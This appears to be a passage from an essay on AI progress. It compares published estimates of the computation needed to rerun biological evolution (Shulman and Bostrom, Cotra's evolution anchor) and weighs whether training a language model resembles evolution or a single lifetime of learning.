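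Evolving whole brains has gone less well. *Complex computation from developmental priors* says that researchers have not managed to systematically discover powerful network designs using artificial evolution. It is also unclear which outer loop is best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) lists several, including evolution and asking a language model to propose new rules as code, and notes that few researchers have compared them directly.

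### What rerunning evolution would cost

If people can't design a good enough learner, they could try to repeat what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do this in one year. They counted neurons, on the assumption that simulating brains is what makes it expensive to test each design. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 100,000, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they added a factor of ten for all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than life:

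10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The most detailed models of neurons take up to about ten million times as much computing as the simple ones, which raises the figure to 10⁴⁴. Models that treat groups of neurons together can take a thousand times less than the simple ones, which lowers it to 10³⁴. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so the bottom is a thousand times lower than their inputs imply. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10¹⁶.

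The best-known later estimate is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI will transform the world. Epoch AI explains that she used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors", to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI capable of this. Her evolution anchor is the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed criticisms of it in 2023, note that it includes all animals, not just our ancestors. She multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations per second to get 10⁴¹ operations.

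Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds. Doing 10⁴¹ operations in a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, takes about 3 × 10³³ operations per second, which is close to the 10³⁴ at the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's calculation. Both are far beyond current computing capacity. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, more than outside estimates give for any model released by the end of 2025, is a hundred trillion times smaller than Cotra's total.

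Both estimates start with the first neurons, which greatly reduces the computation required. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive today, and such cells have existed for about 3.5 billion years. Even if simulating each cell took only one operation per second, including them would require about 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second to rerun evolution in one year, roughly two million times the lower estimate of 10³⁴. The choice of starting point within the age of animals matters much less, since starting 600 million years ago instead of a billion reduces the computation by less than half.

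Starting there is reasonable if engineers can replace neurons with simple units, but these figures leave out the computation needed to evolve neurons, even if that was a hard step. They also assume that one Earth's worth of evolution is normally enough. If a later step succeeded on only one planet in a million, engineers would have to repeat a faithful rerun about a million times.

On the other hand, an engineer wouldn't copy evolution's waste. Much of evolution's search went into traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which. A reduction of 5 would still leave even the least demanding version of the search far out of reach, while a reduction of 25 would let an ordinary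 computer run it. Because this waste is avoidable, Cotra treats her anchor as an upper limit.

Engineers would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in, which neither calculation includes. A realistic world could take far more computation than the brains, but simple games or puzzles might be enough. Because both the savings and the computation needed for the world are so uncertain, the estimates mostly show that copying evolution neuron by neuron is infeasible. They provide little information about how much computation a clever search would need.

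### Whether training a model resembles evolution

Developers have got a long way without rerunning evolution, so something else must be doing part of its job. People disagree about what.

Steven Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime to a training run, and evolution to the researchers who keep improving the code. On this view, people do the work of the outer loop by thinking, so nobody has to run it on a computer. Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, also compares training to a lifetime. He points out that evolution changes a genome only once per generation, while a brain's synapses change constantly, so most of what a person can do must come from the inner loop. His main subject was whether AI systems will develop unintended goals, but the point applies to abilities too.

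If training is like a lifetime, though, today's methods look inefficient. Another of Cotra's anchors is the computing a brain does while it matures. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate for the brain, that is about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is about 36 times the brain's total, and the model was still worse than an adult at many things. Either its learning algorithm was worse than the brain's, or the brain starts with a lot that the model had to learn. Byrnes favours the first explanation and Zador the second. The estimate for the brain could also be off by a factor of a hundred.

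Zador thinks it would be about as accurate to call supervised learning "supervised evolution", because training has to supply both what an animal inherits and what it learns. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that training on text is a kind of "crappy evolution". In his account, the model picks up both knowledge and general procedures, such as how to learn from examples in a prompt, and too much knowledge may get in the way. On this reading, developers already run an outer loop, and gradient descent makes it much more efficient than natural selection. Each example provides information about how to change every weight, while an animal's life provides little more than a count of its offspring.

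Richard Sutton rejects both comparisons. He told Patel that animals don't learn by being shown the right action. He also said that imitating text can't give a model a good starting point for later learning, because the model has no goal to check what it has learned against. He wants AI to learn from experience instead, which still doesn't require rerunning evolution. But if he is right, training on text may not be a substitute for evolution.

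Zador's mixed view, which resembles Hinton's, seems closest to the truth. But neither comparison captures how much the training text already contains. People wrote it using brains that evolution had shaped and knowledge that took thousands of years to accumulate. A model that learns to predict this text can acquire many of the results of that long search without repeating it. This shortcut works best for skills that leave traces in writing, such as arguing or programming. It is less likely to work for the rule a brain uses to change its synapses, because people don't know the rule and can't write it down. If that rule is necessary, engineers will have to find it through neuroscience, their own ideas or an automated search.
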